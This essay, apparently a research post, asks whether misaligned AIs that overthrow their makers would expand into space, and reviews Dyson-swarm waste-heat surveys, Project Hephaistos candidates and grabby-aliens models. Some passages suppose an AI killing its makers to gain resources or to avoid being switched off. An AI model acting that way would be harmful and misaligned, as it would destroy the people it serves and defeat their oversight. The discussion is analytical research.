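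Turchin thought it implausible that the same instability would stop all of 100,000 AIs, but Raiden would not have been surprised if it did. Instability could easily stop most AIs, but to explain an empty sky it would have to stop nearly all of them. For an even chance that none of the 100,000 releases a working probe, each must have no more than about one chance in 144,000 of doing so. Turchin also pointed out that some of the makers might survive their AI's collapse and settle the stars themselves.

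*Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* attributes to Rees and Livio the related suggestion that AI might have no urge to expand because it did not evolve. The post replies that an AI aggressive enough to kill its makers would probably have some interest in expanding. This is a fair point about AIs that kill to gain resources, but an AI could also kill its makers by accident or to stop them from switching it off.

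### AIs that ignore us, and machines that stay tools

De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, reaches almost the opposite conclusion from Raiden, that AIs probably fill the Galaxy and take no interest in us. He starts from the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy:

N = R\* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R\* is the number of stars that form each year, f_p the share with planets, and n_e the number of habitable planets per star. The next three terms are the shares of those planets that develop life, intelligence and detectable technology, and L is how long the technology lasts. Since nobody knows most of these numbers, De Visscher drew them at random from wide ranges, 100,000 times per run, separately for biological civilisations and for AIs. He assumed that AIs arise less often but typically last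 longer, with a median lifetime of a million years, compared with a thousand for biological civilisations.

In the simulation's main scenario, AI dominates the Milky Way in 48 per cent of draws, biological intelligence dominates in 16 per cent, and the Galaxy is empty in 36 per cent. AI dominates the observable universe in 99.5 per cent of draws. But the simulation classes a region as AI-dominated if it contains even one AI, however many biological civilisations it also contains, on the assumption that AI would spread faster. It also excludes the lowest estimates of how often life begins. With those estimates included, about 95 per cent of draws gave an empty galaxy and 70 per cent an empty universe. The simulation therefore doesn't show that alien AIs probably exist.

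In an account he calls "speculative at best", De Visscher imagines an AI that its makers sent out to preserve their species, and that comes to value its own survival and intelligence. It would see us as neither a threat nor a resource, and it would use energy so efficiently that we would not notice it. When two AIs met, they would merge, so no rogue AI would be left to reveal itself.

Earth is made of useful matter, which could give an AI a reason to interfere with it. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an AI leaves a region alone only if it values the region's state or has nothing to gain there, and even an AI that values the region may interfere with it. A paperclip maximiser would have no reason to merge with a rival unless merging produced more paperclips than fighting or staying apart.

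Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, expects AI neither to take over nor to expand. He argues that prosperous species with contraception have too few children to replace themselves. If the world's fertility rate settles at 1.35 children per woman, his model puts the human population below 10,000 soon after the year 3000. Other civilisations would decline in the same way. Machines would do more and more of their work but remain tools, and would stop when their makers died out. He infers that machines do not become conscious, because otherwise we would see them colonising the universe.

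The inference is weak, because the sky would look the same if there were no other civilisations. It also depends on the assumption that machines would need consciousness to expand into space, when they would need only a goal and the ability to plan. An unconscious tool could keep following an instruction to build probes after the person who gave it had died. Under Dougan's forecast, a civilisation would also have centuries to launch a probe, with machines to help.

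### Why a few expanders are enough

An AI catastrophe may not produce one powerful agent with one goal, as a sceptic points out in the comments on *Alien colonization of Earth’s impact the the relative importance of reducing different existential risks*, a post on a forum for people interested in doing the most good. Among other scenarios, the sceptic cites one by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which people may gradually lose influence to many systems that pursue easily measured targets. It is hard to tell whether such a world would send anything into space. The sceptic thinks a superintelligent agent would probably gather resources, but would not put the probability of that, or of any other feature of the aftermath, above 90 per cent. Another commenter expects noticeably fewer AIs to conquer space than to end their civilisations.

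Both could be right and the galaxies could still fill up. If *n* misaligned AIs arise independently and each has a chance *q* of expanding, the chance that none does is

P(none) = (1 − q)ⁿ

If each of 1,000 AIs has a 1 per cent chance of expanding, the chance that none expands is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. We should expect about ten to expand, even though 99 per cent stay at home. With only 100 AIs, the chance that none expands is 37 per cent, so we can be confident that at least one expands only if misaligned AIs are fairly common. A catastrophe that leaves many AIs in charge of one planet may also create several chances for an AI from that planet to expand.

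The formula fails if the AIs are not independent. Suppose there is a probability *s* that some common cause stops all of them. Then

P(none) = s + (1 − s)(1 − q)ⁿ

If *s* is 10 per cent, the chance that none of the 1,000 expands rises from 0.00004 to just over 0.1, and adding more AIs barely reduces it. Much of our uncertainty is of this kind. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that AIs would gather resources probably means that the whole theory might be wrong, not that one AI in ten wouldn't gather them.

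A physical limit on probes would be the most reliable common cause of AIs stopping, because it would apply whatever the AIs wanted. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, propose instead that a civilisation that grows exponentially may exhaust its resources and collapse. This might stop an AI on its first planet, but it is less likely to stop one that has already spread. The speed of light means the volume such an AI can occupy grows no faster than the cube of the elapsed time, which is much slower than exponential growth. A collapse at the centre would also not stop probes that had already left.

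AIs might also fail in the same way because their makers built them alike. Raiden suggests that unstable AIs of different designs could converge on similar behaviour and destroy themselves before launching anything. Or AIs might all decide not to expand. *Simulation-Aware Fermi Prior* lists two possible reasons, the fear of meeting a stronger rival and the fear of living in a simulation whose operators would shut it down if anyone expanded. These fears would have to outweigh the gains for every AI, whatever its goal and however much risk it would accept, so a shared decision is a weaker barrier to expansion than a shared defect. Turchin mentions that an older AI could destroy or capture new ones by sending them messages that work like viruses. That could stop every later AI from expanding, but the messages would have to reach all of them before they expanded, and the older AI might well be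 an expander itself.

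## What telescopes could detect and what surveys have found

If many misaligned AIs exist, a few of them probably expand. Astronomers can look for those without knowing their goals, because any large project uses energy and must release it as heat.

A Dyson swarm that takes in all of a star's light must give off energy at the same rate, or it would heat up until it melted. The energy arrives mostly as visible light and leaves as waste heat, which is infrared radiation. Its temperature depends on the area of the radiating surface. For a shell of radius R around a star of luminosity L,

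L = 4πR²σT⁴

where T is the shell's temperature and σ is a constant of nature, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power.

A shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun has an area of 2.8 × 10²³ square metres. To radiate the Sun's whole output, each square metre must emit about 1,360 watts, which requires a temperature of 394 kelvin, or about 120 °C. A body at temperature T shines most strongly at a wavelength of 2,898/T micrometres, which here is 7.4 micrometres, roughly fifteen times the wavelength at which the Sun is brightest. A shell four times as far out would have half the temperature in kelvin and shine most strongly at twice the wavelength. Astronomers call any such structure a Dyson sphere, even if it is a loose swarm.

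For a whole galaxy, Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, balance the energy like this:

α + ε = γ + ν

Each term is a share of the galaxy's starlight. The swarms absorb α and get ε from other sources. They give off γ as waste heat and ν in other forms, such as radio beams. Searchers usually assume ε and ν are zero, so they expect a galaxy whose swarms absorb 30 per cent of its starlight to lose that much visible light and gain the same amount of infrared. The assumption could be wrong. Olson (2015), in *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations*, mentions engines powered by tiny artificial black holes, which could add heat without dimming the galaxy's starlight.

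### Searches of whole galaxies

In 1999 the astronomer James Annis looked for galaxies full of swarms that block starlight, and found none. A spiral galaxy's rotation speed is a good guide to how bright it should be, because both depend on its mass. Swarms hide a star's light but not its gravity, so a galaxy full of them would look too dim for its mass.

The Ĝ survey (pronounced "G-hat") looked for waste heat using WISE, a NASA space telescope that mapped the whole sky at four infrared wavelengths. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014) set out the method, and *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (2015) applied it to about 100,000 galaxies. None had obviously been taken over. But the survey judged galaxies by their infrared colours, and ordinary dust, bursts of star formation and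 dust-covered black holes can all produce similar colours. Curtis and colleagues estimate that the searches of 1999 and 2015 could rule out only swarms that absorbed at least 50 to 80 per cent of a galaxy's light, so they would have missed a civilisation that used a tenth of it. A paperclip maximiser would probably try to use nearly all the light, so the 2015 survey should have detected one, provided its machinery was warm.

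In *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026) set upper limits on the waste heat from 19,617 galaxies by assuming that all the light WISE detected at 12 or 22 micrometres was waste heat. For a typical galaxy, the limit was less than 3 per cent of the starlight of a galaxy like ours. They conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most 0.016 per cent of nearby galaxies emit 300-kelvin waste heat equal to 21 per cent or more of that starlight.

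That last figure is too strong. It comes from a standard rule that if none of N galaxies shows a signal, the true share is probably below 3/N. But Huang and colleagues count in N only the galaxies too faint in the infrared to contain such a swarm. Their result implies an N of about 18,600, which leaves roughly 1,000 galaxies bright enough to contain one. Any real swarm would be in one of those, or in one of the galaxies they had already removed for having suspicious colours. So the limits alone can't rule out swarms in about 5 per cent of the sample. The infrared light from those galaxies is probably natural, but the method can't confirm it.

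Curtis and colleagues studied only 129 galaxies, but in much more detail. They fitted each galaxy's brightness in 24 bands, from ultraviolet to infrared, with a mixture of stars, dust, a central black hole and a possible swarm. Like a swarm, dust absorbs starlight and gives off heat, but it blocks blue light more than red. Swarms around every kind of star would dim all colours equally.

To test their method's sensitivity, they added simulated swarms at 300 kelvin to the data. In old galaxies with little dust, the method detected about half of the swarms that used 4 to 5 per cent of the starlight. In spirals, which have more dust and young stars, a swarm had to use about 20 per cent to be detected. A model with a swarm did not fit any of the real galaxies better than a model without one. The method had detected a 25 per cent swarm in 112 of the 129 test cases, so they conclude that fewer than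 2.6 per cent of similar galaxies contain one. For 5 per cent swarms, the upper limit is weaker, at 14.6 per cent.

Black holes wrapped in warm dust are the hardest thing to tell from a swarm. The galaxy M77 has one at its centre, and the fit could assign 18 per cent of the galaxy's starlight to a swarm. A real swarm would spread across the galaxy as the stars do, but when Curtis and colleagues left out the centre, the figure fell to 10 per cent, with a margin of error that included zero.

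### Candidates among nearby stars

Searches of individual stars could find an AI that had never left its home star or had only just reached another. In 2024 Suazo and colleagues, working on the Swedish-led Project Hephaistos, searched about 5 million stars within 1,000 light years and reported seven M-dwarfs that gave off more infrared than expected. Each looked as if a partial Dyson swarm at 100 to 300 kelvin was absorbing roughly a tenth of its light.

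WISE cannot separate objects closer than about 6 arcseconds at 12 micrometres, or 12 arcseconds at 22 micrometres (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so a dusty galaxy far behind a star can look like heat from the star itself. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) reported radio sources close to three of the seven candidates, labelled A, B and G. M-dwarfs rarely emit steady radio waves, so background galaxies were a more likely source. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (2025) found that the source near G was the active core of a galaxy about five arcseconds from the star.

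The project later added three more candidates, H, I and J. In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (July 2026), Ren, Garrett and colleagues compared the exact position of each remaining star with the centre of its infrared glow, and searched deeper images for anything behind the star. They found strong evidence of background objects for B and C, and weaker hints for A, E, F, H and J. Only candidates D and I showed no obvious sign of one.

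Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, studied James Webb Space Telescope observations of candidates D and E from 2025 and found a dusty galaxy about one arcsecond from each star, billions of light years behind it. A real swarm at the right temperature would be so close to its star that the two would appear as a single point even to this telescope. Since candidate D passed the earlier check and was still a false alarm, we shouldn't expect much from candidate I. A companion paper, also called *Project Hephaistos* (2026), confirms that the candidates are ordinary M-dwarfs and treats background galaxies as the leading explanation for all ten.

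Suazo and colleagues had expected few such coincidences. They estimated the chance of a suitable galaxy lying within 3.25 arcseconds of a given star at about 1.2 in 100,000. For the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, that gives two or three cases. But Zackrisson and colleagues point out that WISE may have detected some of those stars at those wavelengths only because a galaxy behind them added its light. Applying the same chance to all 5 million stars gives 60 cases. They think 60 is too many, because other checks would have removed some, but ten false alarms are no longer surprising.

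Future searches will need sharper infrared images, or spectra. *Dyson spheres on H-R diagram* (2026) suggests looking for a smooth infrared spectrum without the features that silicate dust produces in natural sources.

### The shape of an expanding domain

Most galaxy searches have looked at nearby galaxies one at a time. Half of the galaxies Huang and colleagues used are less than 300 million light years away. An AI that spread from galaxy to galaxy would change huge blocks of galaxies. Olson calls such a block a domain, and he worked out how one would look from Earth.

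Suppose an AI started 1.5 billion years ago in a galaxy one billion light years away, and spreads at half the speed of light. To keep the numbers simple, ignore the expansion of the universe. The domain is now a sphere with a radius of 750 million light years, but we would see something smaller and lopsided. Light from the near edge has less far to travel, so it shows us the domain at a later time than light from the far edge does. We see a point on the edge if

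r/v + d/c = t

where r is its distance from the AI's home, d its distance from us, v the speed of expansion, c the speed of light and t the time since the AI started. The edge facing us would appear 500 million light years from the home galaxy, and the far edge only 167 million. By Olson's formula, the domain would cover 2.6 per cent of the sky, about 5,000 times the area of the full Moon.

The AI's domain would look so large because apparent size depends on width relative to distance, and both are vast. We could see this AI only if it started more than a billion years ago, because otherwise its light would not have reached us yet. If it had started more than two billion years ago, its probes would already be here. For much of the time between those limits, its domain would be wide enough to fill a noticeable part of the sky.

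Olson repeated the calculation with cosmic expansion included, for speeds from 10 to 90 per cent of lightspeed. In every scenario where he expected any domain to be visible, the typical size of the nearest was between 0.1 and 10 per cent of the sky. In one set of scenarios, it was 2.7 per cent for an AI that spread at a tenth of lightspeed and 0.22 per cent at half of lightspeed. We would probably not see the fastest expanders, because their probes would arrive soon after their light. This relationship between speed and visible size follows from geometry. The distance to the nearest domain also depends on how often expanders arise, which Olson could only estimate from the date at which we appeared.

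Olson therefore suggests narrow, very deep surveys scattered over the sky, rather than an examination of every galaxy out to billions of light years. If a domain covered 1 per cent of the sky, about 300 surveys in random directions would have a 95 per cent chance of hitting it at least once. Curtis and colleagues estimate that settling a galaxy takes between 1 and 100 million years, so nearly every galaxy should be either untouched or fully settled, and the domain's edge should be fairly sharp.

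Domains also weaken the evidence from nearby galaxies, because an AI that had reached our neighbourhood would have taken most of the galaxies in it. Finding 100,000 untouched neighbours is therefore much weaker evidence than 100,000 independent tests would be.

### How an AI might stay dark

In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Sergey Ivliev argues that expansion run by AI would probably be hard to see. Launching one small probe a year for 10,000 years would be enough to visit every star system within about 100 light years. If each probe built two or three more from local material, there would be between a million and a billion outposts within a few million years. They would lie dormant most of the time, signal rarely and keep away from planets with life. If a billion outposts each used 20 terawatts, about as much as humanity does, together they would use roughly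 two parts in 10¹⁵ of the Galaxy's starlight, far too little for any of these surveys to detect.

This might suit an AI that wants backups or information, but a paperclip maximiser would have no reason to leave the starlight unused. The outposts would also have to limit their copying for millions of years, and a single one that didn't could visibly fill the Galaxy. Ivliev doesn't think quiet machines surround us. He would expect an old wave of them to have left traces on the Moon or among the asteroids, where few people have looked. He thinks the simplest explanation is that no civilisation near enough to reach us ever reached that stage.

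An AI that used all the starlight might still escape notice by running cold. The limits that Curtis and colleagues set apply only to swarms warmer than 100 kelvin, because the heat of colder ones is easy to mistake for that of ordinary interstellar dust or falls outside the bands they used. Cold machinery has an advantage for computing, too. Erasing one bit of information takes at least

E = kT ln 2

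where k is Boltzmann's constant, so a computer at half the temperature can erase twice as many bits with the same energy. If our shell around the Sun cooled from 394 to 100 kelvin, it could erase about four times as many bits, but it would need 240 times the area to shed the same heat. An AI that wanted to bend wire would gain much less, because the share of sunlight that an ideal engine could turn into work would rise only from about 93 to 98 per cent. At 3 kelvin, just above the temperature of today's sky, the radiator for a whole galaxy's power would be about 50,000 light years across, by a figure in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026).

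Running cold shifts an AI's waste heat to longer wavelengths but does not reduce the amount. Efficiency doesn't reduce it either, unless the AI also uses less energy, because an efficient machine does more with each joule but still gives off that joule as heat. De Visscher imagined AIs so efficient that we would miss them, but they would have to use less energy, and an AI with an unlimited goal would take all it could get.

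Astronomers have also tested part of the cold range. In 2016 Brian Lacki searched a catalogue from the Planck satellite for galaxies completely enclosed by a screen only slightly warmer than the cosmic microwave background, the faint glow left over from the Big Bang. He found none, a result that covers about three million galaxies. Searches for missing starlight, such as the one by Annis, work at any temperature because they don't rely on detecting heat. The main gap is swarms at tens of kelvin that absorb only part of a galaxy's light. PRIMA, a proposed far-infrared space telescope, could look for those.

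*Megastructures of type-III civilizations orbiting galaxies* (2025) considers machinery outside the galaxy, on orbits several times as wide, where the galaxy's light is no stronger than the microwave background. We might find a heavy structure there if it passed in front of a star and its gravity briefly magnified the star's light.

### Waiting for a colder universe

In 2017 Sandberg, Armstrong and the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposed that advanced civilisations might be asleep. They called this aestivation, after the summer sleep of some animals. As the universe expands, the sky will cool from 2.7 kelvin to around 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, which should take about a trillion years. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, so each joule saved until then could do about 10³⁰ times as much computing. A patient AI that valued computing above all else might collect its resources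 and wait for the sky to cool.

Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that the argument wrongly assumes an AI can get rid of the disorder from its computing only by sending heat into the sky. An AI could instead swap an unwanted bit for a zero from a blank memory, and many natural systems that have not yet reached equilibrium can serve the same purpose. Each unit of order can be used to erase one bit, today or in a trillion years, so waiting doesn't increase the total number of bits the AI can erase, which removes most of the reason to wait.

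*A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* notes that even the gain from a colder sky is available only to an AI that uses almost no power. A surface as cold as the sky gives off almost no heat, so the AI would have to compute almost infinitely slowly.

A sleeping AI would also lose resources by waiting, and trying to prevent those losses would make it easier to detect. Sun-like stars will burn out long before the trillion years are up, and galaxies are drifting out of reach. An AI that wanted to save as much as possible would have to claim galaxies early and put out their stars or store their energy, which would leave large regions of the universe darker than their mass would predict. A paperclip maximiser of Yudkowsky's kind would not wait, since it values every second that a paperclip exists. Ivliev adds that even an AI that waited would have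 reason to send out archives and probes that need few resources in the meantime.

### Telling a misaligned AI from its makers

If a survey did find a block of galaxies glowing in the infrared, we could work out how much power something was using from the amount of heat, and its temperature from the wavelength. As *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* points out, we could not learn from either how many operations the machines were carrying out, still less what the operations were for. In his 2017 paper, Olson suggests that accidents with badly designed superintelligence could be among the largest things anyone can observe, and he uses the same geometry for them as for civilisations.

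An AI pursuing certain goals might give off enough heat for us to detect. Iron makes up about a thousandth of ordinary matter, so an AI whose goal was to make as many steel paperclips as possible would have to make iron from lighter elements. Fusing the whole Sun into iron would release about as much energy as the Sun, at its present output, gives off in 100 billion years. An AI that did this in one billion years would have to give off heat at a hundred times the Sun's present output, and a galaxy full of such projects would emit far more heat than its starlight could supply. The energy figure comes from well-established nuclear physics, but whether any machine could do this is conjecture. A civilisation that quickly used up its fuel for its own purposes would also look much the same from Earth.

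We also couldn't tell a careful civilisation from a patient AI by its choice of stars. Lacki pointed out in 2019 that dim stars are far more numerous than bright ones and last much longer, which makes them the natural choice for anyone planning far ahead.

*Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) finds that at most about one in a million moderately large galaxies gives off artificial radio waves with a power comparable to that of a whole galaxy. Neither radio silence nor a radio signal would show whether the founders or an AI was in charge. A society with many members has reasons to talk, but founders could communicate through narrow beams that miss us, and an AI could broadcast to lure or deceive others. A probe in the solar system would be better evidence, since it would have to carry its instructions.

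## Why a fast expander would go unseen, and how many there could be

We can see an expanding AI only after its light has reached us and before its probes have. If it starts d light years away, its light takes d years to arrive and its probes take d/v years, where v is their speed as a fraction of lightspeed. The difference is the warning time:

warning time = d × (1/v − 1) years

If an AI started 100,000 light years away, about the width of the Milky Way, and travelled at 99 per cent of lightspeed, we would have roughly 1,000 years of warning. If it started a billion light years away, we would have 10 million years. These figures ignore the expansion of the universe, which would lengthen the warning somewhat over the largest distances.

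Ten million years would give astronomers plenty of time to notice the expansion. Halfway through, by Olson's geometry, the AI's domain would already be nearly 5 degrees wide, about nine times the width of the full Moon. But those 10 million years are only 1 per cent of the probes' travel time, and for the other 99 per cent a telescope on Earth would show an untouched galaxy.

### What an empty sky can rule out

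To work out how many expanders we should see, Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, assumes that they appear at random places and all spread at the same speed. He gets two formulas:

g = exp(−αv³s)

E = α(1 − v³)s

- g is the fraction of space that no expander has taken.
- E is the average number of expanders whose light has reached us but whose probes have not.
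- v is the speed of expansion as a fraction of lightspeed.
- α is the appearance rate at its peak, meaning the number of new expanders per billion years in a cube a billion light years on a side, measured at today's distances.
- s measures how much space and time our past light cone contains. Periods when expanders were less likely to appear count for less. Olson puts s at about 1,268, in cubic billions of light years times billions of years.

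The product αs is the average number of expanders that have started anywhere in our past light cone. In a given time, probes travel v times as far as light and so cover v³ times the volume. A share v³ of those expanders would therefore have reached us by now, and the remaining 1 − v³ would be visible in the sky. Our part of space is still free only if no expander started near enough and early enough to have reached us. When the average number of random events is x, the chance of none is exp(−x), which gives the formula for g.

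Suppose expanders have taken half of space. Then αv³s is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, and E is 0.69 × (1/v³ − 1). Because s cancels out, E doesn't depend on Olson's estimate of when civilisations tend to appear.

| Speed of expansion | Warning from a billion light years away | Average number visible | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of lightspeed | 1 billion years | 4.9 | 0.8% |
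| 80% | 250 million years | 0.66 | 52% |
| 90% | 111 million years | 0.26 | 77% |
| 99% | 10 million years | 0.02 | 98% |

If expanders travel at 99 per cent of lightspeed, they could have taken over half the universe and we would still almost certainly see none of them. This is an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because only some places and times contain observers like us. Nearly every expander that started close enough and early enough for us to see would already have reached us, and we would not be here. On average, only 0.7 expanders would have started in our past light cone. The others would be too far away for their light to have reached us.

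The chance of an empty sky can also be written in terms of g alone:

P(none visible) = g^(1/v³ − 1)

For slow expanders the exponent is very large. If AIs spreading at a tenth of lightspeed had taken just 1 per cent of space, the chance of seeing none of them would be about 1 in 23,000. An empty sky is therefore strong evidence against detectable slow expanders, but almost no evidence about very fast ones. Anyone who thinks dust and braking will keep probes well below lightspeed should conclude that expanders are rare.

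That conclusion assumes we would have noticed them. In 2020, Olson wrote that searches at the relevant distances were still in the future. By his formula, a search that could detect only a tenth of the visible expanders would have a 62 per cent chance of finding none, even if AIs moving at half the speed of light had occupied half of space.

### How few it takes to fill the universe

Olson's formulas don't give the appearance rate. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, works backwards from how full the universe is to the rate that would fill it to that extent. His model's only inputs are how often a galaxy produces something that spreads by itself, how fast it spreads, and the earliest date this can happen. He calls the spreading thing an infection, and leaves open whether it consists of probes, what goals it has and whether we could see it. The only effect the model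 requires of it is that civilisations like ours no longer arise where it has been.

Infections that could start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and spread at a tenth of lightspeed would have filled half the universe by now if one galaxy in a million had ever produced one. Near lightspeed, one galaxy in a billion would be enough, or about one star in 10²⁰. If the earliest infections instead started 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang, which allows for the oldest known rocky planets and for evolution as slow as Earth's, the rate would have to be about six times higher.

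The change from a mostly empty universe to a full one is also abrupt, because a rate ten times the one that fills half the universe fills 99.9 per cent of it. Kipping therefore finds it remarkable that the rate should be as low as our existence requires. But if expanders are very rare, there is no coincidence to explain, and his model gives no independent reason to think that any exist.

We can make an estimate by using our existence as evidence. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), a hypothesis gains probability in proportion to the number of observers in our situation it predicts. Olson treats every order of magnitude for the rate α as equally likely, then applies this assumption. Higher rates gain probability because they go with more civilisations like ours, until they are so high that expanders would have filled the universe before we could arise. The chance that at least one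 expander is visible is then 1 − v³, where v is the expansion speed as a fraction of lightspeed. This is 88 per cent at half of lightspeed, 27 per cent at 90 per cent and 3 per cent at 99 per cent.

Kipping applies the same rule to his own model and finds that it most favours a universe that is 63 per cent full. These results depend on the SIA, which philosophers dispute. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2021) uses the SIA to revise estimates of humanity's own chances.

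### The argument from our early arrival

The best-known attempt to estimate the number of expanders uses a different clue, which is when we appeared. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, call expanders "grabby". In their model, a grabby civilisation spreads at a constant speed, visibly changes whatever it takes, and keeps it unless another grabby civilisation takes it. No new grabby civilisation can start inside its territory. To use the model, Hanson and colleagues have to estimate how the chance of a new expander grows with time, how often expanders appear overall, and how fast they spread.

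They base the growth over time on an idea that the physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983. Some stages in the evolution of intelligence may be hard steps, so improbable that each would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. Carter's *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines a hard step as one that is unlikely to happen in the time available. If a planet needs n hard steps and has time T, its chance of completing them all is proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely.

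The same mathematics describes cancer. A cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous, and almost no cell gets them all in a lifetime. About 40 per cent of people develop cancer anyway, because a body has some 3 × 10¹³ cells. Similarly, there are enough planets for a few to succeed even though each one is very unlikely to.

Earth's history gives a rough idea of n. On the rare planets where every hard step succeeds in time, each step takes T/(n + 1) on average, however improbable it was, and so does the period left over at the end. Hanson and colleagues take T to be 5.4 billion years for Earth. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left here, which suggests about four steps. Life appeared roughly 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which suggests twelve or thirteen. They use six as a middle value and treat anything from three to twelve as plausible, a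 wide range based on a single planet.

We seem to have appeared puzzlingly early. The Sun will last about 10 billion years, but the average star will last more than five trillion, according to Grabby Aliens, the website about the model. Most of these long-lived stars are red dwarfs (M-dwarfs). If a planet stayed habitable 500 times as long as Earth and needed six hard steps, its chance of completing them all would be about 10¹⁶ times as high, provided that chance was still small. Nearly all civilisations should therefore appear in the distant future, around small stars. If planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, we are among the earliest 1 per cent of civilisations under almost all the assumptions that Hanson and colleagues tried.

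One proposed explanation for why we arose so early is that expanders will soon take all of space, which sets a deadline for new civilisations to appear. We are early only compared with civilisations that would have arisen trillions of years from now, and the deadline means those will never exist. This explanation works whatever kind of planet life needs. On this view, our early date is evidence that expanders exist, even though we see none.

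To estimate how often expanders appear, Hanson and colleagues assume that our date is typical of the dates at which expanders start, so we are equally likely to be the first, the last or anywhere in between. Our date counts as evidence even if we never expand, because it is when we reached the point where we might. They estimate the speed of expansion from the fact that we see no expanders in the sky. Speeds below about a third of lightspeed fit this very badly, and they conclude that expanders move at more than half of lightspeed.

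They then simulate the history of the universe. A computer scatters possible starting points through space and time, with more at later dates as the hard steps require, and deletes any that an earlier expander would already have reached. The expanders that remain grow until they meet. In the results:

- Expanders have already taken 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume.
- Our descendants would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years, if they also expand. If they stay at home, the wait is at least twice as long.
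- Each expander ends up with between 10⁵ and 3 × 10⁷ galaxies, and those that start earliest tend to get the most.

Even 3 × 10⁷ galaxies is a small fraction of the 20 billion or so that light leaving here could reach. In this model, neighbours stop an AI from spreading long before the expansion of the universe would.

The model also implies that civilisations that never expand, which Hanson and colleagues call quiet, are thinly spread. Quiet civilisations would have to outnumber expanders by more than 10,000 to one for us to expect that even one other civilisation has ever existed in the Milky Way. The ratio would have to exceed ten million to one for us to expect one that is active now, assuming that each lasts a million years.

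None of this depends on the expander's values. Hanson and colleagues say that individual motives are "mostly irrelevant", because whatever spreads best ends up with most of the territory. A misaligned AI such as a paperclip maximiser meets every condition for being grabby. If an AI displaces its makers and then expands, the model counts one expander, just as it would if the makers had expanded themselves. Misaligned AIs could therefore hold anything from none to all of the occupied 40 to 50 per cent.

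### Should we be earlier still?

A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, programmed a version of the model and objected in the comments that it rarely produces a sky like ours. With five hard steps and expansion at a quarter of lightspeed, the typical new civilisation saw 20 expanders covering 17 per cent of its sky. At half lightspeed, it saw two, covering 2 per cent. The reader concluded that either we are very early after all, which was the puzzle the model was meant to solve, or expansion is very close to lightspeed, or we have not searched well enough.

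The reader's two expanders at half the speed of light are fewer than the 4.9 from Olson's formula. One reason is that the formula also counts expanders that could never have started because an earlier one had already taken over their region. Counting them doesn't change the chance of seeing no expanders, since the earlier one would be visible too.

Hanson replied that the reader's results agreed with his own, and that the empty sky is evidence that expansion is fast. The paper concedes that a civilisation that sees an empty sky should think it came earlier than most. How much earlier depends on how fast expanders spread. At half of lightspeed, a civilisation that arises when expanders hold a tenth of space has a 48 per cent chance of seeing no expanders. For one that arises when they hold half, the chance is under 1 per cent. If expanders are that slow, we have probably arisen while they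 hold far less than the 40 to 50 per cent in the headline result. At 90 per cent of lightspeed, the chance falls only from 96 to 77 per cent between the same two points, so the headline result changes little.

The paper's detailed results show the same thing. In its example with six hard steps and expansion at half the speed of light, at least three-quarters of new expanders can already see another when they start. The simulations also approximate the appearance rate as a simple power of time. Hanson and colleagues found that this approximation is worst when we are among the first to arise, unless the number of hard steps is large. If we are early, we should have less confidence in their estimates of how long it will be until we meet an expander and how many galaxies each expander gets.

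Another commenter complained that expansion near lightspeed would be invisible until it arrived, so the assumed speed alone explained why we see no aliens. The complaint is partly right. If expanders travelling at 99 per cent of lightspeed have taken half of space, the chance of our seeing an empty sky is 98 per cent, compared with 100 per cent if there are no expanders. Looking at the sky barely helps us distinguish the two cases, so the evidence that fast expanders exist has to come almost entirely from how early we appeared in the universe's history.

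Expanders may instead be slower, and we may have failed to notice them. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* questions the assumption that every expander eventually becomes highly visible. Hanson and colleagues consider the possibility that territories look only slightly different from untouched space. In that case, we can't infer expanders' speed from the empty sky, and astronomers might find long circular arcs where a territory's edge crosses the sky.

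### Do red dwarfs have inhabitants?

Most of the later times at which we might have lived would have been on planets around red dwarfs. If those planets never produce observers, it is much less surprising that we live so early. *Solar Hegemony* (Kipping 2025) tests this idea using two facts: we live early in the age of stars, and we orbit a Sun-like star although about three-quarters of stars are red dwarfs. Kipping simulated the births and deaths of a million stars and assessed how well various explanations predict both facts.

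By Kipping's figures, the explanation that small stars have no observers accounts for our situation about 1,600 times as well as luck does. He also tested a universal deadline, possibly caused by expanders, after which no new observers appear. The deadline did about 23 times as well as luck, but about 70 times worse than the first explanation. It can explain why we are early, but not why we orbit the Sun, because red dwarfs already outnumber Sun-like stars.

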